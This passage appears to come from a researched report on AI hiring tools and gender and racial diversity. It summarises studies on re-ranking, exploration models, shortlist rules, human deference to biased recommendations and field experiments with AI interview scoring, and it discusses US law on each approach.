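When a recruiter searches for accountants in Chicago, for example, the system calculates the proportions of men and women among everyone who matches, using the gender it has inferred for each person. Those proportions become the target. A model scores the candidates, and the re-ranking algorithm fills the list from the top. At each place, it checks how many people of each gender the list should contain by then. The minimum is the target share multiplied by the number of places so far, rounded down, and the maximum is the same figure rounded up.

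If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the algorithm adds that group's best remaining candidate. Otherwise, it adds the highest-scoring candidate from any group that is still below its maximum. Suppose 40% of matching candidates are women, the best men score 0.95, 0.93 and 0.91, and the best women score 0.80 and 0.78.

| Place | Minimum women so far | Minimum men so far | Candidate added |
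|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Man, 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Man, 0.93 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Woman, 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | Man, 0.91 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | Woman, 0.78 |

Women receive two of the first five places, which matches the target, and candidates of the same sex stay in order of their scores.

In 2018 LinkedIn tested the algorithm for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of users, half of whom received re-ranked results. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%, the "nearly threefold" increase that Geyik and colleagues report. A search counted as representative only if no gender fell below its minimum at any point in the list, so even a small shortfall disqualified it. The increase therefore does not mean that three times as many women appeared in the results, received messages or got jobs. Before the change, the worse-off gender typically had about 77% of its target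 share of the top 100 places, and afterwards it had about 99%.

Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates answered positively changed significantly. LinkedIn took this as a sign that the quality of results had not suffered, and introduced re-ranking for all users of the tool. Re-ranking had made some team recommenders much less accurate, but researchers had measured accuracy by whether the recommenders reproduced past teams. Recruiters' behaviour is a better test, though still an indirect one. The published message figures do not separate men from women, so they can't show whether recruiters contacted more women.

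In simulations, re-ranking lowered the quality of the list, as measured by the model's own scores. The simple algorithm above lowered it the least, but it can fail to meet a group's minimum when there are four or more groups, such as combinations of race and sex, because two groups may need the same place in the list. Geyik and colleagues provide a more complicated version that always meets the minimums.

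LinkedIn's target also keeps women's share of the results close to their share of the candidates who match the search. An employer could set a higher target, but any effect on the diversity of hires would depend on how recruiters use the more balanced list.

### Interviewing people the model is unsure about

Hiding details and re-ranking don't teach a model anything about groups it has rarely seen. Li and colleagues designed one that tries to learn about them. An ordinary supervised model picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of success. Theirs adds a bonus for uncertainty, so it explores applicants who differ from those in its data. It then learns from the results. For a single feature, the score is:

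score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × |x − x̄| / √V

Here x is the applicant's value for the feature, x̄ is its average in the training data, and V is the sum of squared differences from that average. The real model combines many features in the same way. Researchers call the result an upper confidence bound because it is roughly the most optimistic estimate the data allow.

Suppose the firm has interviewed 2,500 people, of whom 100 had a philosophy degree. If x is 1 for philosophy graduates and 0 for everyone else, x̄ is 0.04 and V is 96 (2,500 × 0.04 × 0.96). A philosophy graduate's bonus is then 1.96 × 0.96 / √96, or 0.19. The table also shows what happens after the firm interviews 300 more philosophy graduates and hires 15% of them.

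| Applicant | Predicted chance | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common degree, at first | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Philosophy degree, at first | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Common degree, after 300 more interviews | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Philosophy degree, after 300 more interviews | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The philosopher starts in first place but loses the lead because the interviews don't raise the predicted chance. If the interviews had gone better than expected, the prediction would have risen and the model would have kept choosing philosophers. Exploration therefore lets a group prove itself but doesn't guarantee it a share of places.

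Li and colleagues tested this on applications submitted from January 2018 to April 2019 to the Fortune 500 company they studied. Black and Hispanic people made up 13.3% of these applicants. Each method selected as many people for interview as the firm's recruiters had. The third column shows the selection rate of Black and Hispanic applicants divided by that of everyone else, so 1 means equal rates.

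| Method | Black and Hispanic share of those selected | Their selection rate relative to others | Share hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 0.68 | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 0.29 | 32% |
| Exploration | 24.3% | 2.1 | 27% |
| Exploration without data on race, ethnicity or gender | 14% | 1.1 | Slightly below 27% |
| Supervised learning with a quota | 19% | 1.5 | About 10% |

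Exploration more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic people selected and nearly tripled the share hired, compared with the recruiters. It also raised women's share from 34% to 38%, slightly less than supervised learning did.

However, exploration favored Black and Hispanic applicants, who were selected about twice as often as other applicants, a gap that would fail the four-fifths rule. The version without demographic data came much closer to equal rates. Asian applicants gained most from removing the data, because they were very common at this firm, which had reduced their exploration bonus. Their share of those selected rose from 43% to 63%, while white applicants' share fell from 33% to 23%.

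### How the hiring rates were estimated

The 32% and 27% in the table are estimates, because nobody knows whether the firm would have hired the many applicants it never interviewed. Li and colleagues used three methods to deal with this.

The first comparison covered only applicants the firm had interviewed. It compared the models' selections with those of a model trained to imitate the recruiters, with each model selecting its top half. The firm had hired 17% of the people selected only by the exploration model and 6% of those selected only by the recruiter-imitation model. This comparison uses real outcomes but doesn't cover applicants rejected before an interview.

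To include applicants who were not interviewed, the researchers gave more weight to interviewed people who resembled applicants whom recruiters usually rejected. If recruiters had interviewed one in ten similar applicants, the one interviewed counted as ten. This weighting produced the 32% and 27% figures. It works only if recruiters did not reject the other nine because of something missing from the data. This condition seems to have held at this firm, although recruiters saw the names of universities and the data recorded only their rank.

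The third method was to study borderline applicants, who got an interview only because the firm had randomly assigned them to a lenient recruiter. The firm hired about 8.5% of those with high exploration scores and 6.3% of those with low scores, a difference that could be due to chance. Following the model in borderline cases might therefore help only a little. The much larger gain in the table depends on letting the model replace most of the recruiters' choices, which no employer tested in this study.

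Li and colleagues found no clear learning over the 16 months, perhaps because the archive held so few outcomes to learn from. In a simulation in which Black applicants became steadily more likely to succeed, the exploration model adjusted to the change sooner than the supervised model. When the quality of applicants from a minority group fell instead, the exploration model selected far fewer of them.

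The quota in the table did badly partly because it applied to each batch of 100 applicants separately. The people selected from each batch had to match the makeup of the applicant pool, which meant selecting about one Black or Hispanic person per batch, however strong or weak the candidates were. A quota over a longer period might do better.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

There is a simple argument that correcting a biased tool must lower the quality of the people it selects. If scores correctly predict who will do well, replacing a high scorer with a low scorer lowers expected quality. Removing information can also make predictions worse. Results from Li and colleagues give this some support, since exploration had a hiring rate five points below supervised learning, and hiding demographic data lowered it slightly further.

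Critics reply that a biased measure of accuracy can make a biased tool look better. In the earlier example, the firm's managers hired 80 of 160 strong men and 10 of 40 strong women. If accuracy is measured as the share of shortlisted candidates the managers hired, a tool that shortlists all 200 scores 45% (90 of 200), while a tool that shortlists only the men scores 50% (80 of 160). The second tool scores higher even though it overlooks 40 strong candidates and finds no better ones.

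This could also affect the exploration study, because its measure of quality was whether the firm's managers hired the candidate. If managers undervalued Black and Hispanic candidates, the 27% understates how good the exploration model's choices were. If they favored those candidates, it overstates it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be biased, and say their results show whether a model improves decisions by the firm's own standards. Too few of the people hired had performance data for job performance to be a practical alternative.

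Correcting a tool can still make it less accurate, even when the measure it relies on is biased. The managers could have hired the same 10 of 40 women if only half as many of those women had been strong, and a tool that shortlisted all 40 would then be making mistakes. The firm can't use its hiring records to tell these cases apart, so it needs evidence that depends less on the same managers, such as work samples marked without names.

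How much correcting a tool lowers the quality of hires also depends on what the tool is compared with. The exploration model did slightly worse than the supervised model on the firm's measure, but both did far better than the recruiters. A firm with a poor hiring process may be able to improve both quality and diversity, even if it would eventually have to choose between them.

### What US law allows

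Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, in the U.S. Code (2011), forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer therefore cannot correct a gap by adding points to one group's scores or giving that group a lower cut-off. The next provision makes it unlawful for any of these characteristics to be a motivating factor in an employment practice.

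The ban applies even when the aim is to reduce adverse impact. An employer with a gap in selection rates must therefore look for a correction that applies to everyone, or show that the job requires the test. One option is to lower the cut-off for all applicants. Under guidelines from the EEOC (2000), which the agency has moved to rescind, a cut-off should normally reflect acceptable proficiency in the workforce. If ranking applicants has more adverse impact than using a cut-off, the employer needs enough evidence of the test's validity and usefulness to justify ranking.

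Hiding the same details on every résumé and telling the model to ignore race and sex carry the least legal risk, because both treat all applicants alike. Editing a model's internal representations probably carries similar risk, since it moves everyone to the same midpoint without checking anyone's race or sex. Someone could still object that the developer used race and sex to design the edit.

Re-ranking is riskier because the algorithm uses a person's gender to decide their place in the ranking. LinkedIn applies it to search results, before most of the people listed have applied for anything. An employer that used the same method to choose interviewees would move some applicants ahead of higher scorers because of their sex. The employer could argue that an AI score is not an employment-related test, but it would still have to deal with the rule on motivating factors. Separate cut-offs for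 men and women, which some designs use to produce a balanced shortlist, come even closer to what the statute forbids.

Exploration is in between. The version that selected 24.3% Black and Hispanic applicants used race, ethnicity and gender in its predictions and its exploration bonus, so two otherwise identical applicants could receive different scores. The version without those data avoids this problem and still selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, with a much higher estimated hiring rate. For a US employer, this second version is more promising, but it first needs a trial in which the applicants it selects are interviewed.

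## Does a more diverse shortlist lead to more diverse hires?

A more diverse shortlist usually leads to more diverse hires, but diversity increases less among hires than on the shortlist. Even a manager with no preference between men and women can undo much of the effect of a balanced shortlist if she selects for the same qualities the software used to produce it. Managers may also prefer one group, and people often follow a tool's advice even when it is biased.

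### A balanced shortlist and an unbiased manager

Parasurama and Ipeirotis model hiring in two stages. An algorithm scores all applicants and shortlists equal numbers of men and women, a rule known as equal selection. A manager then scores everyone on the shortlist herself and hires the highest scorers, regardless of sex. In the basic model, men and women are equally good on average, and neither the algorithm nor the manager is biased. The result depends on how closely the manager's scores agree with the algorithm's.

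Suppose 70 men and 30 women, equally good on average, apply for five jobs, and the algorithm shortlists the ten men and ten women it ranks highest. If the manager ranks people exactly as the algorithm does, she hires its top five from the whole pool. All five are on the shortlist, because anyone in the overall top five is also in the top ten for their sex. Women are 30% of the applicants, so on average 1.5 of the five hires are women.

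Without the rule, the algorithm would have shortlisted its top 20, including six women on average, and the manager would have hired the same five people. The rule therefore gives interviews to about four more women but doesn't change who gets the jobs.

If the two rankings are unrelated, the manager is equally likely to choose any of the 20 people on the shortlist. Half of them are women, so she hires 2.5 women on average.

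Most real cases fall in between. To fill ten places for each sex, the algorithm takes the top third of the women but only the top seventh of the men, so the shortlisted women have lower scores on average. If scores follow a normal distribution, the gap is about half a standard deviation. How much of it reappears in the manager's scores depends on the correlation between the two sets of scores:

average gap in the manager's scores = correlation × average gap in the algorithm's scores

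| Correlation between the two scores | Gap in the manager's scores, in standard deviations | Women among the five hired, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.43 | 0.21 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 1.5 |

When the correlation is 1, the manager hires 15% of the shortlisted women and 35% of the shortlisted men, an impact ratio of 0.43. An auditor who checked only her decisions might conclude that she discriminates, even though she applied the same standard to everyone. Parasurama and Ipeirotis warn that employers could make this mistake and lose trust in the policy.

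The result also depends on who applies. If the women are better qualified than the men on average, perhaps because women who expect discrimination apply only when they are very well qualified, they will do well without the rule. If the women are less qualified on average, the rule achieves even less than the table shows.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis also prove that less agreement between the algorithm and the manager can improve the quality of hires, as long as the algorithm predicts job performance equally well. Two assessments of the same résumé are likely to contain the same mistakes, whereas a work sample and an interview can each provide different information. An employer choosing between two equally accurate tools should therefore prefer the one that agrees less with its managers. A tool trained on managers' past decisions would be a poor choice by this standard, because it is built to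 agree with them.

### Simulations with real applications

Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated the correlation in practice using records of 799,108 applications for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology companies. They trained one model to predict whether a recruiter would shortlist an applicant, and another to predict whether a hiring manager would advance the applicant after a first interview. Both models used only the résumé and details of the job.

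The correlation between the two models' rankings averaged 0.43. It was higher for finance (0.49) and engineering (0.45) than for HR (0.40) or legal and public relations jobs (0.35). The researchers think this is probably because résumés show technical skills more clearly than soft skills, so recruiters and managers agree about them more.

They then estimated what equal selection would have done in jobs where women were less than half of the applicants. These estimates come from simulations on past data. None of the companies used the rule, and no manager saw the simulated shortlists.

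| Type of job | Women among applicants | Women on the shortlist | Women among finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Product and design | 33% | 50% | 43% |
| Finance and accounting | 35% | 50% | 45% |
| Legal and public relations | 35% | 50% | 44% |
| Customer service | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| HR | 41% | 50% | 46% |

Finalists are the people who pass the first interview. The share of women among finalists matches the share among hires only if later interviewers advance men and women at equal rates, which the researchers assume they do.

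Overall, the rule closed about half of the gap between women's share of applicants and 50%. Engineering gained 13 percentage points, more than any other type of job, although Parasurama and Ipeirotis describe it as a field where the rule does less. Engineering ended with the lowest share of women because it started with the lowest. Finance had the highest correlation and still closed two thirds of its gap, so the correlation explains only part of the difference between jobs.

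The simulations may underestimate the rule's effect. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the second model scored only 0.68 at predicting managers' decisions. Managers learn things in interviews that aren't on a résumé, so they probably agree with a résumé-screening algorithm less than the two models agree with each other. If they do agree less, more women would be hired than in the simulations.

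Managers' reactions could instead make the rule less effective. The model assumes managers judge candidates as before, even if they know about the rule. Parasurama and Ipeirotis cite research showing that affirmative action can lead people to see minority candidates as less competent, including candidates who didn't benefit from it.

### Choosing candidates who can win over the manager

Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose a different algorithm, which they call complementary. It also shortlists equal numbers of men and women with high screening scores, but it uses the second model to predict the manager's scores and tries to make the average predicted score the same for the men and women on the shortlist. It aims to find good candidates whom managers would probably overlook but who can compete by the managers' own standards.

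Suppose a shortlist has one place left for a woman. Anna has a screening score of 80 and a predicted score of 50 from the manager, while Beth has 77 and 75. Ordinary equal selection shortlists Anna, who is unlikely to get the job. The complementary algorithm would probably shortlist Beth, whose screening score is almost as high and whose predicted score from the manager is much higher.

In simulations of seven screening methods, the complementary algorithm produced the highest share of women among those hired, with little loss of expected quality. Demographic parity did worse than having no rule because it removed an advantage women had at these companies, where recruiters had shortlisted them at a higher rate than men.

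The evidence on diversity is stronger than the evidence on quality, because the records contained no measure of job performance. The researchers instead generated artificial quality scores and assumed how closely the algorithm's and the manager's scores would match them. The algorithm can also narrow the gap between the manager's scores for men and women by shortlisting men she is likely to rate lower, which would help women by weakening their competition. A US employer would face the same legal problem as with separate cut-offs, because the algorithm uses each applicant's sex to decide who goes forward.

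If managers undervalue women who took career breaks, the complementary algorithm will tend to shortlist women who didn't, because it predicts managers' opinions. The firm may then hire more women without becoming any fairer to those who took breaks.

### When people prefer one sex for a job

Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *What You See Is What You Get?*, tested whether balanced lists still lead to balanced choices when the people choosing have their own preferences. They showed more than 4,900 online participants eight fictional candidates and asked them to pick four to recommend to a friend. They randomly gave each profile a male or female name and pronouns, so neither sex was better qualified on average, and varied how many of the eight were women.

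In some professions that one sex dominates, such a balanced list was enough to correct the bias in people's choices. But for nannies and obstetrician-gynaecologists, no mix of candidates fully corrected it, even one with far more of one sex. The participant's own sex also affected the direction and strength of the bias. Because the profiles were equally good, the remaining bias came from people's preferences rather than from the weaker average scores that equal selection can produce.

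The order of a list can matter as well as who is on it. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020), 1,079 online participants acted as employers choosing workers for shopping, event staffing and moving house. For each task, they saw ten profiles based on real ones from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring casual workers, and picked their top four. Some saw TaskRabbit's own order, some saw a random order, and others saw a list the researchers had re-ranked with LinkedIn's algorithm.

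Each list had seven men and three women. The re-ranking target was 42% women, matching women's share of workers on the site. In one list, TaskRabbit had placed the women eighth, ninth and tenth. LinkedIn's rule would move them to third, fifth and eighth without changing who is on the list.

Re-ranking generally led people to choose more women. It worked better when the women's profiles resembled the men's, and less well for tasks where employers had a persistent preference for one sex. It made little difference where people already chose men and women at equal rates. Some participants acted on their own ideas of fairness, for example by choosing from the bottom of the list to give inexperienced workers a chance. Others knowingly favoured one sex for one task and made up for it in another.

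The researchers deliberately used lists in which women ranked low, so re-ranking would probably change less on an ordinary list. The participants in both experiments were members of the public who would never work with the person they chose. Professional recruiters may have weaker preferences or hide them better.

### How closely people follow biased advice

A tool can also influence a manager by recommending whom to choose. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the University of Washington experiment in which people followed biased recommendations up to 90% of the time. In it, 528 US adults made 1,526 screening decisions for 16 occupations.

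In each decision, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Two were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any decision in which someone chose him. Each remaining decision therefore favoured either two white candidates and one non-white candidate, or one white candidate and two non-white candidates. Participants first decided without help, then with simulated AI recommendations that had different levels of bias. The researchers based the moderate level on the behaviour of real embedding models.

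| AI recommendations | Chose more white candidates, high-status jobs | Chose more white candidates, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One white candidate and one other | 49% | 54% |
| Usually favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Always favoured white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Usually favoured the others | 25% | 23% |
| Always favoured the others | 9% | 14% |

When the tool was moderately biased, participants copied it almost exactly. For high-status jobs, the tool favoured white candidates in 74% of cases, and participants favoured them in 75%. Participants resisted slightly when the bias was extreme.

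The biased tool changed the result in roughly 40% of cases, not 90%, because participants would have chosen mostly white candidates about half the time without any advice. The candidates were also equally qualified, so the experiment shows that biased advice can settle a close decision, but not that people would choose a clearly worse candidate because a tool recommended one.

People who distrusted the tool were influenced less by it, but they were still influenced. When it always favoured non-white candidates for high-status jobs, people who considered its recommendations poor were still about 45% less likely to choose mostly white candidates than they were without it. Hiring experience made no clear difference, although few participants were professional recruiters. Some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status. This seemed to make them about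 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically clear.

Such deference could also weaken equal selection. If a manager sees the algorithm's scores and adjusts her own towards them, the two sets of scores become more correlated. In the earlier example, raising the correlation from 0.43 to 0.8 would reduce the expected number of women hired from 2.1 to 1.7. An employer could avoid this by giving managers the shortlist in random order and without scores, though none of these studies tested that arrangement.

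### Explanations and company guidelines

Other changes might encourage managers to look beyond a tool's first choice. According to ZME Science, the odds of choosing a woman rose by 154% when an AI tool gave diversity-related explanations and by 308% when the organisation had diversity guidelines. The odds were 437% higher for a senior job than for a junior one.

These figures come from an experiment that Wilkens, Lutzeyer and colleagues published in 2025 as *Augmenting Diversity in Hiring Decisions with Artificial Intelligence Tools* in *The International Journal of Human Resource Management*. The participants were 139 people with HR expertise, who made 278 hiring decisions, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Publication in IJHRM* (2025). Each participant chose a chief radiologist and a medical technical assistant from lists of five candidates that a simulated tool had ranked. Men were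 first, third and fifth on each list, and women second and fourth. The man in first place and the woman in second were almost equally qualified.

An increase of 308% in the odds doesn't mean that four times as many people chose a woman. The change in probability depends on the starting probability p:

new probability = rp / (1 − p + rp)

Here r is the factor that multiplies the odds, 4.08 for an increase of 308%. Neither ZME Science nor the university gives the starting probabilities, so the table uses three assumed values. At 40%, people would choose women as often as they would if they picked at random from the list.

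| Assumed starting probability of choosing a woman | With diversity-related explanations (r = 2.54) | With company guidelines (r = 4.08) | For the senior job instead of the junior one (r = 5.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 31% | 37% |
| 20% | 39% | 50% | 57% |
| 40% | 63% | 73% | 78% |

All of these effects would be large, but 278 decisions are too few to measure them precisely. The guidelines also told participants what their imaginary employer wanted, so the result may show compliance rather than better judgement. The difference between the two jobs is the hardest finding to apply, because a radiologist's job differs from an assistant's in many ways and an employer can't make a junior job senior to get a more diverse result.

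According to the university's summary, a reliable tool alone was not enough to promote diversity. That fits the study's design, since anyone who accepted the tool's first choice hired a man.

### Is human review a safeguard?

Many employers rely on human reviewers to catch a tool's mistakes. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Their own experiment suggests that human review may have little effect when the reviewer is in a hurry and the tool marks the candidates it recommends.

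Better evidence for human review comes from working recruiters. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, a tool recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look at these recommendations before doing their own search, or ignore them. They then contacted about 23 people per job.

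Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's selection rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The tool alone, using its top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who ignored the tool | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the tool, choosing from its list | 0.79 |
| The same recruiters, searching for themselves afterwards | 0.88 |
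| The same recruiters, all their choices together | 0.85 |

The clearest sign of correction is in the jobs where recruiters checked the tool. Its top recommendations for those jobs had a ratio of 0.71, and the people recruiters contacted from its list had a ratio of 0.79. Both ratios cover the same jobs, so differences between jobs can't explain the gap.

It is less certain that the tool made recruiters fairer than they would have been alone. Recruiters chose when to use it, partly based on the job's industry and how difficult the job seemed, so the ratios of 0.85 and 0.81 may reflect different kinds of job. The paper's text also gives the difference between them as 0.063, although its averages differ by only 0.041.

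A ratio below 1 doesn't prove unequal treatment, because Kaya and Bogers compared the people contacted with everyone whose CV was online, whether or not they suited the job. If more of the vacancies were in male-dominated fields, recruiters would contact men at a higher rate even if they treated suitable candidates alike. Jobindex also has no data on who was hired.

Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, consciously or not. But the search results hid names, photographs and gender, which would have made this difficult. A simpler explanation is that recruiters used different criteria from the tool's and were free to look elsewhere. Recruiters viewed an average of 106 CVs per job, and women's relative rate was higher among the people they contacted than among those they only viewed. By contrast, participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment had five candidates,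 four minutes and no way to search for more.

Human reviewers can also introduce bias. In a field experiment by Avery and co-authors, evaluators rated women lower than men, but showing them the applicants' AI scores closed the gap. The effect of AI recommendations can differ between groups. *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias* describes an online experiment with 194 participants in which AI recommendations reduced discrimination against older and female candidates but seemed to lead people to select fewer candidates of a foreign race.

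A more accurate tool may make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel", in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a higher-quality AI.

Human review is therefore an unreliable safeguard unless the reviewer has time, independent information and permission to disagree with the tool. She also needs to see some of the applicants it rejected. In the example with 100 applicants, a manager who reviews only the shortlist never sees the other 80, so she can't correct the tool's mistakes about them. An employer could mix a random sample of rejected applications with recommended ones, hide the scores, and compare reviewers' judgements with the tool's. If reviewers agree with the tool much more often when they can see its scores, they are probably deferring to it.

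## Have AI tools made hiring more diverse in field experiments?

AI assessment has put more women on shortlists in field experiments, in which researchers randomly assign real applicants or recruiters to different hiring processes. It has also changed who completes an application, sometimes in women's favour and sometimes against them. None of the four main experiments has shown that hires became more diverse.

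### Telling applicants that AI will assess them

*Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) reports a field experiment in which the researchers recruited for a real web developer job in the US between November 2021 and February 2022. They invited all 726 people who expressed interest, about three quarters of whom were men, to an online interview where applicants typed answers to five questions. They randomly chose whether each invitation said that AI software or a hiring team would evaluate the answers.

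| Evaluator named in the invitation | Women who completed | Men who completed | Women's share of completed applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring team | 52% | 60% | 22% |
| AI software | 69% | 48% | 29% |

Mentioning AI changed the gap in completion rates from 9 points in men's favour to 22 points in women's favour. According to the paper's summary, women's completion rate was 27 to 30 points higher than men's when AI was used, but those figures are the change in the gap.

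Women's share of completed applications rose from 22% to 29%, partly because men dropped out, which an employer might not count as a gain. The researchers found no sign that the quality of applicants changed. However, the completion rates imply that only about 50 women received the AI invitation, so chance could explain the rise.

A separate survey of 129 people in the US tech workforce suggests a reason for the result. Women were more likely to expect bias against themselves from human evaluators than from AI, while men expected no difference.

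### Showing evaluators the AI's scores

Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci then asked people working in tech to assess the completed applications, as an outsourced hiring team would. They randomly varied whether evaluators saw the applicants' names and the AI's scores. Evaluators who saw the names but not the scores gave women lower ratings. Showing the scores as well corrected this, but so did hiding the names. An employer whose applicants typed their answers could therefore have removed this bias without buying any software.

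The researchers also combined the two experiments to compare hiring with and without AI at both stages. AI raised women's representation by 30% in the top half of evaluated applicants and by 160% in the top tenth. The second figure is less reliable because only about 120 people completed the interview after an AI invitation, so the top tenth would be about a dozen people.

The AI was a commercial product whose vendor markets it as unbiased but does not explain how it checks for bias. The researchers estimate that the tool would have had to be substantially biased against women to produce less gender diversity than hiring without it. That estimate depends on the evaluators in this experiment, who marked women down. A tool with the same bias could reduce gender diversity at a firm whose recruiters treat men and women alike.

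### Recorded interviews drive applicants away

The 2026 study by Avery and colleagues, which compared recruiters' and AI scores for the same interviews, also measured how the interview format affects who stays in the process. Starting in April 2024, the researchers advertised for programmers, web designers and content creators in the US, and 3,296 people applied. They randomly assigned 2,535 applicants to a recorded one-way interview and 94 to a live Zoom interview with the same questions. The other 667 only had to click a link to confirm their interest. The researchers worked with an interview platform that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies used at the time.

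In the group that only had to click, 85% continued, compared with 68% in the live-interview group and 40% in the recorded-interview group. Some of the 45-point gap between the first and last groups reflects the effort any interview takes, but far fewer applicants dropped out of the live-interview group, even though they had to schedule the interview.

Recorded interviews also drove away strong applicants. Among people whose CVs scored in the top quarter, 89% continued when they only had to click a link, 70% when they had a live interview and 40% when they had a recorded one.

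Men and women were equally likely to click the link, but women were 5.1 percentage points less likely to complete a recorded interview. Women's completion rate was about 88% of men's, which would pass the four-fifths rule. The difference still raised the male share of the remaining pool by about 5 percentage points, an estimate of borderline statistical significance. The researchers found no similar difference by race.

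AI does not seem to have caused the dropout. The researchers told about half of the people invited to a recorded interview that AI would evaluate it and the other half that a hiring team would. The completion rate was 3 percentage points lower in the group told about AI, a difference that chance could explain. Asking for video instead of audio lowered completion by 6 points.

This experiment also casts doubt on the earlier finding that women prefer AI assessment. Mentioning AI narrowed the gap between men and women by only 2 points, with a margin of error of about 8, so a shift of 27 to 30 points, as in the first experiment, is very unlikely in this setting. The newer estimate is more reliable because more than 500 women received an invitation that mentioned AI. The results may also differ because people react differently to typed and recorded interviews, or because attitudes to AI changed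 between 2021 and 2024. Employers can't count on more women applying just because they announce that AI will assess applicants.

To find out why people dropped out, Avery and colleagues showed 606 people with relevant skills an invitation to either a recorded or a live interview. Those who saw the recorded version thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% for the live version. They also rated the process less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.8. Telling people that the employer had invited only 3% of applicants, rather than 75%, raised their stated likelihood of completing the interview from 6.5 to 8.5 out of 10. Employers might therefore lose fewer people if they invited fewer applicants and told them so. However, this was a hypothetical exercise, and people may be less likely to complete an interview than they say.

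### AI shortlists with more women and minority candidates

The platform's AI and four professional recruiters separately scored 1,019 completed interviews on the same criteria. The recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, while the AI used only transcripts. Its developers had trained it on human experts' ratings of earlier interviews.

Avery and colleagues then compared the applicants each method ranked in its top quarter. Under-represented minorities here are mostly Black and Hispanic applicants. The table also includes a commercial tool that scored the CVs of all applicants, including those who never completed an interview.

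| Who or what chose the top quarter | Women | Under-represented minorities |
|---|---|---|
| CV-scoring tool, all applicants | 44% | 29% |
| Recruiters, completed interviews | 37% | 30% |
| AI, completed interviews | 52% | 37% |

The share of women was 15 percentage points higher on the AI's list than on the recruiters' list, and the share of minority candidates was 7 points higher. The paper's comparison of the top tenth is misleading because the recruiters gave so many identical scores that their "top tenth" was the same list as their top quarter. That comparison shows a larger gap, with women making up 58% of the AI's list and 37% of the recruiters'.

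The mix of jobs could also have affected the shortlists. Women were 21% of applicants for the programming job and 71% for the content job, and the researchers do not say whether they drew up a separate shortlist for each. If they ranked everyone together, a method that gave applicants for the content job higher scores would have shortlisted more women for that reason alone. The job mix can't explain the whole pattern, because the AI still gave women higher scores than the recruiters did when the researchers standardised scores within each job.

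The difference between the lists doesn't show which was fairer. On average, the AI scored women a quarter of a standard deviation above men, while the recruiters scored them about a tenth of a standard deviation below. Women may have given better answers that the recruiters undervalued, or the AI may have given higher scores to ways of speaking more common among women. To tell which, the researchers would need to measure how well each person could do the job.

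### The net effect on women

Recorded interviews reduced women's share of the pool, while AI scoring increased their share of the shortlist. The paper does not combine the two effects, but its figures allow a rough calculation. For any group of evaluators:

odds that a shortlisted person is a woman = odds that a person in the pool is a woman × evaluators' relative preference for women

Women were 41.2% of the people with scored interviews and 37.1% of the recruiters' top quarter. The recruiters' relative preference for women was (37.1 / 62.9) / (41.2 / 58.8), or 0.84, where 1 would mean no preference. If recorded interviews had not deterred more women than men, women would have been about 46% of the pool and, with the same recruiter preference, about 42% of the shortlist.

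| Process | Women on the shortlist |
|---|---|
| Recruiters' scores, without the extra dropout among women | About 42% |
| Recruiters' scores, with it | 37% |
| AI scores, with it | 52% |

Switching to both recorded interviews and AI scoring would therefore raise women's share by about 10 percentage points. Adopting recorded interviews but keeping human scoring would lower it by about 5 points. The calculation assumes that the women who dropped out would have scored like those who stayed, which nobody can check.

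Raising women's share of the shortlist also doesn't help the roughly 60% of invited women who never completed an interview. Fewer people abandon live interviews, so an employer might do better by having AI score transcripts of those, but the researchers did not test how that would affect women's share.

### Did the AI choose better candidates?

A year after the applications, Avery and colleagues found LinkedIn profiles for about 80% of the people they looked up. The table shows how much a person's chance of each outcome rose when their score was one standard deviation higher.

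| Outcome on LinkedIn | AI interview score | Recruiters' interview score | CV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New job or role | 7.2 points | 3.9 points | 4.3 points |
| In work, if unemployed when applying | 7.9 points | No clear effect | 5.4 points |
| Senior job title | 6.1 points | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The AI's scores predicted all three outcomes best, though they explained only about 2% of the variation in who got a new job. In a direct comparison with the recruiters, the AI's advantage was clear for seniority but borderline for the other two outcomes.

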